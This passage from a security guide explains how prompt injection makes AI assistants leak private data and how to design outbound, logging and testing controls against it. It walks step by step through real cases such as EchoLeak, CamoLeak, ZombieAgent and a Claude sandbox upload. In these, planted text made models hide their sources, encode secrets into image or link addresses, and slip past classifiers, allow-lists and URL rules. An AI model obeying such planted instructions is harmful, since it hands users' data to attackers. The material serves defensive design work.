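The allow-list stopped every request even though the agent tried to send data in every run, which agrees with Rahman and Kim's result for their own allow-list. The filters are harder to judge. The suspicious-address filter rejected certain domain endings and words such as "collect" and "steal", which an attacker could easily avoid. For the last row, Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when the filter is active, but they don't explain how the model could detect the filter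 before its first request. These rows may reflect a quirk of the test program.

The setup favoured the attacker, with one small model, a minimal system prompt and the secrets in plain view. The paper is therefore better evidence about where to put a control than about how often current products leak data. The attacker's server was also clearly not on the allow-list, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a permitted host passes data on.

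### Displaying the model's answer as a live page

Chat models usually write in Markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, links and images. The application converts it into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser then loads any images. The formatting makes answers easier to read, but loading images also lets anyone who controls the model make the reader's browser contact a server.

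EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files. The attacker sent the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email, the planted text told it to put the most sensitive data in its context into the address of an image. The attack got past four protections, as Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains:

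1. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier missed it.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown.
3. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load material. It blocked the attacker's server, but it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received.
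4. Copilot normally named the sources of its answers. The email told the reader never to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

The research group Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

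A content security policy controls which server the browser contacts, but not what that server does next. Microsoft's policy permitted more than two dozen hosts or groups of hosts, and one host that relayed requests was enough to defeat it.

GitHub's policy for Copilot Chat, its coding assistant, was stricter and permitted images only from servers that GitHub owned. One of them, called Camo, fetches outside images for ordinary GitHub pages. Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed with a code that outsiders can't forge, so it rejects any new address that a manipulated model writes to carry stolen text.

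Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher avoided this limit by getting GitHub to sign one image address for each letter and symbol in advance. A hidden comment in a pull request then made Copilot display the images at those addresses in the order that spelled out private text. Copilot had the access rights of whoever viewed the pull request, and the researcher obtained the description of an unfixed security flaw from a private repository. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat and reported the problem fixed as of August 14, 2025.

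In June 2026 the same error reappeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot cleaned up each answer to make it safe to display only after the model had finished writing it, but showed the answer as it was being written, so the browser could load an image before the clean-up. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), the request then reached the attacker through Bing's image search, which the policy permitted. Bing was on the list of permitted hosts that Ravia had published a year earlier. Repairing the Teams route evidently hadn't led to a review that caught the problem with Bing.

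### Permitting a host where anyone can hold an account

Claude can run code in a sandbox. In 2025 Anthropic gave the sandbox limited network access. By default it could reach only a short list of hosts, mostly sites for downloading software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own API, which customers use to send requests to Claude and upload files.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that this host serves everyone with an Anthropic account, including attackers. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a document whose planted instructions made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to the attacker's account using the attacker's key. Each upload could contain up to 30 megabytes. Claude often refused the instructions until Rehberger mixed them with harmless code.

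Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later, the company confirmed that such reports are in scope and blamed a process error. He suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The following January, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same weakness in another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, using a folder of confidential property documents.

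Willison has collected similar cases in other products.

| Product | Permitted host | How data reached an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman, an email program | Google Docs | A form there stores data that arrives in an address, and anyone can create one |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | The researchers registered the domain themselves |
| Antigravity, Google's coding tool | webhook.site | Anyone can create an address there and read the requests sent to it |

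A reviewer should therefore find out what a stranger can do on each permitted host. A host is unsafe if a stranger can store data there, read its request log, or make it fetch another address. The Salesforce case shows that a safe host can become unsafe when its owner lets the domain expire, so the list of permitted hosts needs regular checks.

### Forgetting shared places that outsiders can read

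In the Google Calendar case, data could reach an attacker without any suspicious web request. Google's assistant, Gemini, can read a user's calendar and create events. The security company Miggo found that an attacker could put instructions in the description of an ordinary invitation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule. Gemini then wrote information about private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could see in some companies' calendar setups.

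Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes the result as a way around Google Calendar's privacy controls. Google confirmed and mitigated the flaw before Miggo published its findings in January 2026. A network filter would not have helped, because the data stayed inside Google's service.

Shared folders, team channels, code repositories and ticket comments can leak data in the same way. For each tool that writes data, a reviewer needs to check who can read the result, including people who might gain access later. The application's code should then set who can read it. For example, a calendar tool can always create private events with no other attendees, with no argument that lets the model change this.

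### Ready-made addresses

Developers can also try to prevent leaks by letting the model open addresses it receives but not ones it writes itself. OpenAI did this after ShadowLeak, an attack in which ChatGPT added stolen data to the end of an attacker's address. After the change, ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as it had received it.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researcher Zvika Babo got past this rule. The attacker's email listed a web address for each letter and digit and one for a space, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. Babo also made a separate set for each position in the text, so that the attacker could restore the order if requests arrived out of sequence. For letters and digits, this takes 36 addresses per position, or 360 for a ten-character secret. Babo reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it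 on December 16, about three weeks before Infosecurity Magazine covered it in *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

The rule failed because the choice of address conveys information, just as the choice of a tool's argument does. Each request conveys about 5.2 bits with a list of 36 addresses and 12 bits with a list of 4,096. A ten-digit phone number holds about 33 bits, so in principle it could leak in seven requests with the shorter list and three with the longer one.

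Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages had a similar gap. It opened only addresses that the user had typed, that the search tool had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site whose links Claude followed to spell out a name one letter at a time. He learned a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, as Willison reported in July 2026.

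ChatGPT now automatically loads only addresses that a crawler has already found on the open web, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). For any other address, it tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The crawler has no access to user data, so an address containing one person's private data is unlikely to be in its records.

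However, those records can include addresses an attacker prepared in advance. Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that anyone with a large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, and could use thousands to send more data with each visit. He suggests saving responses for a few minutes or refusing to open the same page twice in a session. These measures would make the attack harder, but ZombieAgent already avoids repeats by using a separate address for each position, so an attacker with enough indexed pages could still send a short secret.

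The "only addresses from the user" rule can also fail when developers copy it because, as Willison points out, many applications paste untrusted text into the part of the context reserved for the user's message. In the helpdesk, that part would contain the customer's ticket, so the rule would allow any address an attacker wrote there.

### Setting up outbound controls

The safest starting point is an application that can't contact anything, to which developers then add the few destinations it needs. The controls come in this order:

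1. **Turn off the network by default.** Programs that run the model's tools or generated code get no direct connection. This includes server-name lookups, which leaked data from Claude Code in 2025.
2. **Send permitted traffic through an outbound proxy.** This is a separate program that every outgoing request must pass through, and its rules are outside the model's reach.
3. **Fix the host and the account.** The proxy deletes any key that comes with a request and adds the company's own. Under this rule, the file upload in Rehberger's attack would have gone to the user's account instead of the attacker's.
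4. **Refuse redirects.** The proxy applies the same rule as the narrow web tools, but to all traffic.
5. **Display the answer as text.** Code removes or disables links, images and HTML before any part of the answer appears. It can then add bold type or lists itself.
6. **Show only images that were saved beforehand.** The application keeps its own copies of approved images, and the model chooses from them by number.
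7. **Turn off link previews.** Applications that post to Slack can do this for their own messages with two settings, as Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, notes.
8. **Limit and record requests.** Lan and colleagues recommend a limit for each session and a check across all of its requests, since a split secret looks harmless one piece at a time.

An application must make its safe copies of images before the model reads any private data. If a server instead fetches each image when the answer appears, it hides the reader's browser from the attacker but still sends the attacker the image's address, which can contain private data. The Teams service, Bing's image search and GitHub's Camo all relayed requests this way.

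Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read only the server's name. To enforce a rule about accounts, the proxy has to either decrypt each request, which some programs reject, or make the request itself, as a credential broker does. For a small application, the broker is usually simpler because it already has a record of which account belongs to each connector.

A content security policy is still useful as a second layer in case the display code has a bug. For the helpdesk's staff screens, it can allow images only from a single server that holds just the company's own files and never fetches anything.

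Adding a destination requires changing the proxy's rules, so a feature that would have taken an afternoon may wait several days for a reviewer. Developers under pressure may then ask for a broader rule, such as one that allows every address ending in a cloud provider's domain name. That rule lets the application send data to any of the provider's customers, including an attacker who rents a server there.

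### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced an optional setting called Lockdown Mode in February 2026 and began extending it to personal ChatGPT accounts in June. It blocks the last step of a theft, the request that carries data out, but does not block the earlier steps. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's effects as of early December 2026.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only |
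| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode, which work through many steps alone | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | Users can't approve network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Uploaded files, memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |
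| Connected apps in personal accounts | Limits on live access and on actions that write data |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide |

Limiting ChatGPT's browsing to saved copies of pages removes one way to send data out, because reading a copy sends no request to the site's owner. A saved page can still contain planted instructions, which can cause a wrong answer or, since memory stays on, possibly a false memory. OpenAI says the setting doesn't prevent injections and can't guarantee that no data will leak.

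Connected apps are probably the largest gap for companies. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid allowing actions that write data, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the result. An administrator who let an app create calendar events without checking who could see them would reopen the route Miggo found. The advice is sound, but following it requires administrators to examine each app's sharing rules.

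Users with personal accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat from the message box. A planted instruction can't click the button, but it might make the model tell the user that the task requires turning the setting off. OpenAI doesn't report testing this. People refuse dangerous requests at low rates, which suggests that some users would comply.

Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed rules that a prompt can't override. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI has other protections in normal use. Its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes one that detects when an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, then blocks the request or asks the user to confirm. This method depends on detection and the user's judgment, so it gives weaker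 assurance than always blocking the connection.

### How much normal use depends on outbound access

Willison calls external communication "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful. An assistant usually needs its private data and the untrusted text it reads, but outbound connections are fewer, and ordinary code can block them without understanding language. Vendors' fixes support this view. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat but kept the assistant's access to private code and other people's pull requests.

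His argument is strongest for assistants that answer questions for the person who asked. An employee who asks Copilot to summarise last week's email loses little if the summary contains no outside images. It is weaker for three other kinds of work:

- **Research on the web.** Each search and page visit sends something to someone. Saved copies help, but they may be out of date or missing, and OpenAI turned deep research off completely in Lockdown Mode.
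- **Correspondence.** An assistant that answers email has to send text to outsiders. Das and colleagues found that a rule against sending after reading the inbox made this task impossible.
- **Coding.** Agents download components from public sites, several of which also accept uploads from anyone. A company can provide a read-only mirror, which is its own copy of approved components, but someone has to maintain it.

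Anthropic has argued for keeping the connections and having software judge each action. It commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running Auto Mode. This is a strong result, but repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent. Counting each scenario once, no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of about 4%.

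Willison wants independent confirmation and doubts that such a check could stop attacks in which an ordinary-looking set-up instruction installs a malicious component that itself steals the data. A network limit could stop that component from contacting the attacker's server, however the model or the classifier had assessed it. The two controls work well together for a coding agent, because the classifier can also catch harmful actions that never use the network, such as deleting files.

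Blocking outbound channels protects only against theft, so the limits on tools and accounts remain necessary.

### The helpdesk's remaining channels

The helpdesk has to answer its customers, so its developers can't remove its ability to send data out. They can, however, set in advance where each kind of data can go.

| Route | Who receives the data | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reply email | The customer's address on file | Text only, with up to three links that code adds |
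| Ticket notes | Staff | Only staff can make a note visible to customers |
| Status page and manual site | The company | The two narrow tools |
| Model provider | The company's own account | The proxy deletes any other key |
| Logging vendor | The vendor's staff | None so far |

A reply email can leak data even when it goes to the right customer. A supplier could plant instructions in a contract it shares with one of the helpdesk's customers. If those instructions reach the planner, the reply could include an image whose address points to the supplier's server and contains the customer's invoice details. When the customer's mail program loads the image, it would send those details to the supplier.

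Sending plain text doesn't fully prevent this, because many mail programs turn anything that looks like a web address into a link. Code therefore removes every web address the planner writes. The planner can choose up to three of the 200 manual pages by number, and code adds links to them. If the customer clicks one, only the company's own site receives the request.

This filter will mistake some file names for web addresses. For example, ".md" is both a common ending for documentation files and Moldova's internet domain, so the filter may remove "readme.md" from a reply explaining that file. The company can exempt the file names its products use, as long as none is also a domain that an attacker could register.

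Customers will notice that replies no longer include screenshots or links to other companies' instructions. Staff can move the most useful screenshots into the manual, where customers can see them with one click. The team should also check who reads each address on file. Some customers register a shared mailbox that outside contractors can open, so those contractors will also have access to every reply about invoices.

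## Recording attacks without copying customers' data

The logging vendor is the only outbound channel that the helpdesk's developers haven't yet restricted. The first design sends it a full trace of every run, and the vendor keeps each trace for 90 days. After an attack, the trace may be the only record of what the model read and did.

A trace of an attack is unusually sensitive because it records the planted text together with whatever data the model had already gathered. In the first design, that includes the customer's account records and the database key. Even if a control blocked the theft at the last step, anyone who can read the trace can see that data, and often the web address the model wrote to send it out.

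More people can usually read logs than the records copied into them. For example, perhaps only the customer and a few billing staff can open an invoice, while engineers on several teams, contractors and the vendor's staff can search the logs. The copies also stay the same when the original changes. If a customer deletes a contract, the traces that quoted it keep the text until they expire.

### How many passages the traces copy

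A common compromise is to keep full text only for flagged runs, where a detector or a failed check suggested an attack. Suppose the helpdesk flags 0.5% of its runs and each run uses eight passages, five for the planner and three old tickets for the reader. At 1,000 tickets a day, it copies 40 passages a day into its traces, or 3,600 over 90 days.

The total grows with use. If the company lets its 1,000 tenants use the assistant to answer their own customers' questions, and each tenant's customers ask 200 questions a day, the assistant will run 200,000 times a day and flag 1,000 of those runs.

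| What the traces keep | Passages copied a day | Passages held once the store fills |
|---|---|---|
| Every run, for 90 days | 1,600,000 | 144,000,000 |
| Flagged runs, for 90 days | 8,000 | 720,000 |
| Flagged runs, for 30 days | 8,000 | 240,000 |

The 720,000 copies equal 36% of the 2 million passages in the search index, although some passages will appear more than once. Few of the copies relate to attacks. If one run in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches them all, 20 of the 1,000 flagged runs are attacks and the other 980 are ordinary customers' runs.

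### Keys and conversations in log stores

In January 2025 the security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes, Wiz's researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open and fully control without a password. One table held more than a million log entries dating back to January 6, including chat histories and API keys in plain text.

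DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Fortune (2025) covered the exposure at the end of that month. Wiz's researchers examined only the database's contents and did not test how much further they could get. Their account does not establish whether anyone else had found it first. The database held logs and had no password, so anyone who found it could read the same material that an attacker would otherwise have to extract from a model through prompt injection.

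Logs on a developer's own machine can be just as revealing. *Soei* (2026) describes a tool that turns coding agents' logs into a compact record and reports a test on five months of one developer's work. In 16 of 45 sessions, the raw logs contained credential-like strings, which appeared in 1,326 records. Of those records, 654 were the agent's own messages, 628 were arguments it had passed to tools, and only 44 were prompts the developer had typed, so a scan of typed prompts alone would have missed 97% of them.

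Some of those strings may be false alarms. The 208 more certain matches were copies of just five keys, about 42 each on average. This agrees with Kenney and colleagues' account of how a key spreads once it enters a model's context.

Agents can also read their own logs. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two related agent platforms. They say such platforms' log files lack removal of sensitive values, control over who may read the file, and a way to detect changes to it. In one group of tests, a harmless request led the agent to open its log and disclose the credentials there. On SeClaw, the most heavily protected of the three, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 on these tests and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, where 1 is fully secure. Protection therefore depended largely on the user's choice of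 model. Keeping logs where no agent can read them would remove that dependence.

### Attacks that act again from the log

A stored attack is still text that can steer a model or make a browser contact a server. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates this with a mock tool for checking the identity of a bank's customers:

1. The tool gave a model an applicant's personal details together with text from the web, which included a planted instruction.
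2. The model wrote an answer containing an image whose address carried the applicant's details.
3. A second model checked the answer and blocked it, so the tool's user never saw it.
4. A developer opened the blocked conversation in OpenAI's log page to investigate.
5. The log page displayed the answer with its formatting and loaded the image, which sent the applicant's passport and financial details to the attacker's server.

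The tool's defence worked, but the later review leaked the data. Applications that strip images or show plain text were exposed in the same way, because their protections didn't apply to OpenAI's page. Stripping an image can also make a review more likely. PromptArmor shows an answer from the search service Perplexity that was nearly empty after the service removed the image. A user who gives such an answer a thumbs-down may send it to a developer for review.

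PromptArmor reported the flaw on November 17, 2025. Bugcrowd, which sorts such reports for OpenAI, closed it on December 4 as not applicable. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on January 22, 2026, saying that a fix was under way.

Attackers can also use a log to inject instructions into a model that summarises it. *The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, examined Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains the logs of programs running on Google's cloud. A program that requests a web page normally sends a short label identifying itself, and servers usually record the label. Tenable put instructions in that label and sent the request to a test server that required no login. When someone playing the victim pressed the button to explain the log entry, Gemini's summary included Tenable's message and a phishing link. The page hid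 the planted text unless the reader expanded a details section.

Tenable's demonstration stopped at the phishing link. Because Gemini had permission to query a company's cloud resources, Tenable's researchers think the same route could have made it look them up and write what it found into a link. Google's fix stops log summaries from displaying clickable links. But a model that searches logs for attacks still reads the text most likely to mislead it, and planted text could distort its summary, for example by describing an intrusion as routine maintenance.

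Security teams may also repeat a real attack by saving it as a test case. If the test program has working tools and the attacker's address is still in the text, an attack that succeeds during the test sends data to the attacker. Coding agents read the files in a project, including its tests, so a saved attack can also reach an agent that nobody meant to test. Training a detector on raw traces copies customers' text into the training data, and deleting a customer's records later won't remove whatever the model has retained.

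### Why investigators want the raw text

Investigators need some recorded text, so recording none isn't a workable way to avoid copying customers' data. In its guidance on running MCP servers, Red Hat says a company should be able to reconstruct which user or session issued which prompt, which tool call followed, and what happened as a result. The company can't tell customers what an attacker took if it has no record of what the model read.

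Small changes in wording can decide whether an attack works, as Rahman and Kim's paraphrases showed. If software cleans up the stored text, for example by removing invisible characters, investigators may test the saved copy, see the attack fail and wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe.

Redaction, which means removing or replacing sensitive values, can also destroy evidence. If an attacker encodes an instruction as a long string of letters and digits, a scanner might mistake it for a key and replace it with a marker, deleting the attack from the record. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a less disruptive method that swaps each sensitive value for a made-up one in the same format. A model rerun on the saved text then receives a plausible key in the right place, so its behaviour should be closer to the original than it would be with a marker.

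Even an exact copy of the text may not reproduce the attack, because a model can respond to the same input differently each time. Investigators also need the model's version and settings and the system prompt's version, none of which contain customer data.

Niu and colleagues accept detailed logging because it lets people check what happened. But they consider it a flaw to leave sensitive or attacker-written text on disk without access control, redaction or protection against tampering.

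### What tracing software records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, which many logging products accept. A span is a record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should not capture system instructions, user messages or model answers by default, but should let developers switch this on. Recording tool arguments, tool results and the text of search queries is also optional.

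OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how content capture changes the monitoring data from VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant. By default, the data includes the model's name, the number of tokens and the duration of each call. Switching on content capture adds full prompts, system prompts, tool arguments and tool results.

For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the span, so that the company can control access to each separately. Developers can add a function, called a hook, that receives the text and may change or upload it before the software records anything. The software should run the hook on every call, even if the company keeps only a sample of its spans. A team that keeps 1% of its spans to save money could therefore still upload the text of all 200,000 daily runs, unless the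 hook selects which ones to save.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are not final. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On August 21 they were still marked as in development and had no official release. Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports this kind of data, but the advice to write a content policy before turning on text capture is free to follow. The policy should state which environments may record text, who may read it and when the company deletes it.

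Other tracing products have chosen the opposite default:

- OpenLLMetry, a tracing library, writes prompts, answers and embeddings into its spans unless developers turn this off, according to Traceloop's *Prompts, Completions and Embeddings*.
- The AI integrations of Sentry, a company that monitors software for errors, collect prompts, system instructions, answers, and the arguments and results of tool calls, as Sentry's *Data Privacy* explains.
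- OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, included the inputs and outputs of models and tools in its traces by default, according to its 2025 code on GitHub.

A reviewer can't tell what an application records just from knowing that it uses OpenTelemetry. The quickest check is to run one made-up ticket through the application and read what the vendor receives.

### What redaction misses

Vendors offer to remove sensitive values after they receive the text, but their rules may be narrow. Sentry's default scrubbing removes five kinds of value from AI conversations: email addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers, US social security numbers and bearer tokens, a common form of access token. Sentry applies fewer rules to these conversations than to other data so that they stay readable. The list does not include customers' names, home addresses, contract terms or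 most passwords. The scrubbing happens on Sentry's servers, after the text has left the company that recorded it.

Scanners that look for keys miss them in unusual places. *SlotGuard* reports that an audit of agent logs found a key in a list of running programs, printed by a debugging command. The key was inside a longer command, as the fallback value for a missing setting. A scanner that looks for a known vendor's prefix, or for a line that simply assigns a value to a setting, can easily overlook it. Chen and colleagues found that printed output caused most of the leaks in agent skills, and they list removing credentials from that output as an open problem.

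Measured results for leak prevention vary widely with the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Soei's filter, applied before storage to one developer's logs | Credential-like records fell from 1,326 to 0 |
| SeClaw, whose defences include a check for leaks, averaged over five models | Successful attacks on credentials fell from 42.6% to 30.5% |
| Rahman and Kim's guard on outgoing requests | Stopped the encodings it knew but not a simple cipher |

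Soei's zero comes from a search for known patterns after the filter ran, so a key in an unfamiliar format could have passed both the filter and the search. SeClaw's figure is a comparison with OpenClaw, and SeClaw's other defences may have contributed to the difference. Even if the leak check caused the whole reduction, about 72% of the successful attacks remained. Niu and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had left credentials out of its messages on OpenClaw, put the real values into the arguments of SeClaw's tools because the tools' format had a required field to fill. Traces record those arguments, including the credentials.

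None of these tests measures redaction of names and addresses in support tickets, so the helpdesk team needs its own figure. A redactor that removes most sensitive values can still leave some in many traces. If each trace contains ten sensitive values and the redactor has an independent 95% chance of removing each one, the chance that it removes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Of 1,000 flagged runs a day, about 400 would keep at least one value. If the chance per value were 99%, about 96 would.

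The team can estimate the redactor's miss rate by marking every sensitive value in a few dozen old traces by hand and counting how many the redactor leaves. It can also add made-up values to test traces and search for them after redaction. Even if the redactor catches all of 300 values, its miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. Redaction is useful as a second layer, but the design shouldn't depend on it.

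### Splitting the record

The helpdesk can keep two records. A routine record covers every run and contains almost no text, while a separate store holds the raw text of flagged runs. The team sets them up in seven steps:

1. **Write a routine record for every run.** It contains the run's number and time, the tenant's number, the versions of the model and system prompt, the values in the reader's form, the name of each tool called, and whether code allowed or refused each call. Kenney and colleagues advise keeping the same kinds of identifiers and decisions. They also advise stripping cookies, login headers, secrets in web addresses, and signed addresses, which open a file for anyone who has the link.
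2. **Replace text with references and keyed digests.** The record gives the number of each passage the model read. For the ticket, the reply and each passage, it adds a digest, a short string that code computes from the text and a secret key.
3. **Redact before anything leaves the application.** The routine record should contain no free text, but sooner or later a developer will add an error message to it. The filter runs on the company's own servers, before the vendor receives the record.
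4. **Put the raw text of flagged runs in an encrypted store.** The company runs this store itself and uses a different encryption key for each tenant. Recognised API keys get a made-up substitute in the same format, and everything else stays exactly as the model received it.
5. **Delete the raw text after 30 days.** An investigator can place a hold on particular runs, with an expiry date.
6. **Log every opening.** Staff give a case number to open a run, and a team that doesn't investigate attacks reviews the list of openings. No agent has access to the store.
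7. **Display everything as plain text.** The viewer shows invisible characters as codes, and it makes no links and loads no images.

The display rule also covers alerts. If the detector posts a flagged answer to a Slack channel, the link preview can fetch the attacker's address before anyone reads the message. An alert should therefore contain only the run's number and the name of the check that failed. If staff want a model to summarise flagged runs, that model should, like the helpdesk's reader, see only one tenant's text at a time, have no tools and produce plain text.

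Digests let staff find repeated attacks without reading every copy. Identical text always produces the same digest, so 300 tickets with the same digest need only one review. Reading 1,000 flagged runs a day at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours. The method finds only exact copies, because changing one character produces a different digest.

The digest needs a secret key because an attacker could otherwise guess short values. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card can compute an ordinary digest for all of them in seconds. With a keyed digest, someone who steals the records can't test a guess without also stealing the key. All tenants share one key for digests of ticket text, so that staff can spot the same attack in several tenants' queues. Digests of passages and replies use a separate key for each tenant, because matching digests could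 reveal that two customers hold the same document.

Deleting a tenant's encryption key makes all of its raw text unreadable, including copies in backups, so the company can quickly honour a request to erase a departing customer's data. Because each tenant has its own key, staff can't search the raw text of all tenants at once, and investigating an attack on 50 tenants means opening 50 parts of the store.

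The 30-day limit is a compromise. In the Cline case, 20 days passed between the hostile issue and the release of the altered program, so a 14-day limit would have deleted the copy of the attack by then. A 30-day limit would have kept it, and stores two-thirds fewer copies than a 90-day limit. If an attack is discovered after two months, only its routine record will remain.

Filtering before storage needs little computing power. On one laptop processor core, Soei processed 42,398 events in 2.34 seconds, including its filter, and cut 76.1 megabytes of logs to 15.2. If each of the 200,000 daily runs produced ten events, processing a day's events at that speed would take under two minutes. A redactor that uses a language model to recognise names would be much slower.

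### One flagged run, before and after

In this invented example, a ticket arrives on December 3, 2026, with a complaint about a billing page and a planted passage.

| Part of the run | Trace in the first design | Routine record in the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company name, sender's name and email address | Tenant 417 |
| System prompt | Full text, including the database key | Version 31 |
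| Ticket | Full text, including the planted passage | Digest; 2,140 characters; flagged by the detector |
| Form | None | Category 4, product 12, no invoice |
| Search results | Full text of eight passages | Eight passage numbers, each with a digest |
| Account lookup | Every field of the account | "Invoices"; allowed; three returned |
| Tool call | A web address with account data written into it | "Service status", product 12; allowed |
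| Reply | Full text | Digest; one web address removed |
| Raw text | In the same trace, at the vendor, for 90 days | In the company's encrypted store until January 2, 2027 |

The new record is short partly because the tools are narrow. The entry "Service status, product 12" fully describes the call and contains nothing about the customer. A team that kept a general tool would have to record its arguments in full, including any customer data in them, or be unable to tell what the tool did.

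The record shows that a flagged ticket led to one permitted lookup and one permitted status request, and that code removed a web address from the reply. Staff can find every other ticket with the same text and check whether any caused a refused call. They open the raw text to read the planted instructions. They turn the attack into a test by rewriting it around an invented customer and changing the attacker's address to one ending in ".invalid", which is reserved so that it never leads anywhere.

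For the 99.5% of runs that nobody flags, the company keeps no extra copy of the text. If an attack went unnoticed, investigators can still read the original ticket in the ticket system, fetch the passages by number and compare digests to check that neither has changed. If a customer has since edited or deleted a document, investigators will know that the model read a different version but can't recover it. Engineers investigating ordinary complaints have the same difficulty and will need a few more minutes for each one.

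The vendor still learns from the routine records how often each tenant asks for help and about which products, and a run of forms in the "cancel subscription" category might reveal that a customer plans to leave. Using numbers instead of names helps only while the list that matches them stays inside the company, so that list belongs in the customer database, where the vendor's key doesn't work.

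## Testing a design and deciding whether it passes

The redesigned helpdesk depends on rules that code enforces, such as limiting each lookup to the sender's account. Whoever approves the design needs evidence that the running system enforces those rules. Testing should start with the code alone. The tester assumes that an attacker controls the model, and so sends the worst possible tool calls straight to the handlers. Adding the model and planting hostile text is worthwhile only once the code refuses all those calls.

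### Sending the worst calls directly

*Parallax* (2026) describes an open-source agent system that researchers first tested with the model in place. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused every attack in the test set whether the system's protections were on or off, so the test couldn't distinguish a protected system from an unprotected one. The researchers then removed the model and sent 280 harmful calls directly to the part of the system that approves actions. This exposed missing rules, including rules for files that hold credentials. After repairs, the system blocked 277 of the 280 harmful calls and none of 50 legitimate ones. A stricter setting blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate calls.

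Written policy rules decided only 43 of those cases. A trained classifier and a second language model decided nearly all the others, and the second model misjudged the three calls that got through. A reviewer should therefore check which component refused each call, because a result that depends on a model needs the statistics described below.

The test calls also need varied arguments, because ordinary attacks can fail to show that one check is weaker than another. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several versions of a monitor, which is code that checks each tool call before it runs. The paper used 33 harmful calls with disguised arguments, such as a second recipient added to an email or a file path that leads out of its folder. A simple argument check let 18 through, a hardened check let 6 through, and a check tied to the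 user's specific task let 1 through. When real models read ordinary planted text, the simple and hardened checks performed almost identically, because the models didn't disguise anything.

A tester can try every permitted input to a narrow tool. The helpdesk's status tool accepts 20 products and its manual tool accepts 200 page numbers, so 220 calls cover them all. For lookups, a tester can use each tenant's token to request every other tenant's account. With 1,000 tenants, that takes 999,000 requests, or about five and a half hours at 20 milliseconds each.

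A correct rule helps only if the live system applies it. Each time the *Parallax* system starts, it tries several actions that should fail, such as writing a file outside the sandbox and contacting an unauthorised address. If any of them succeeds, the system refuses to start. The helpdesk can test its proxy and its search token the same way.

### Planting canaries

A canary is a unique, made-up value that proves a leak if it appears in the wrong place. In a test copy of the helpdesk, the team plants one for each tenant, one in each private store and one in place of each of the five keys. They list where each canary belongs, so if one turns up in the logging vendor's traces, they can tell which store it came from.

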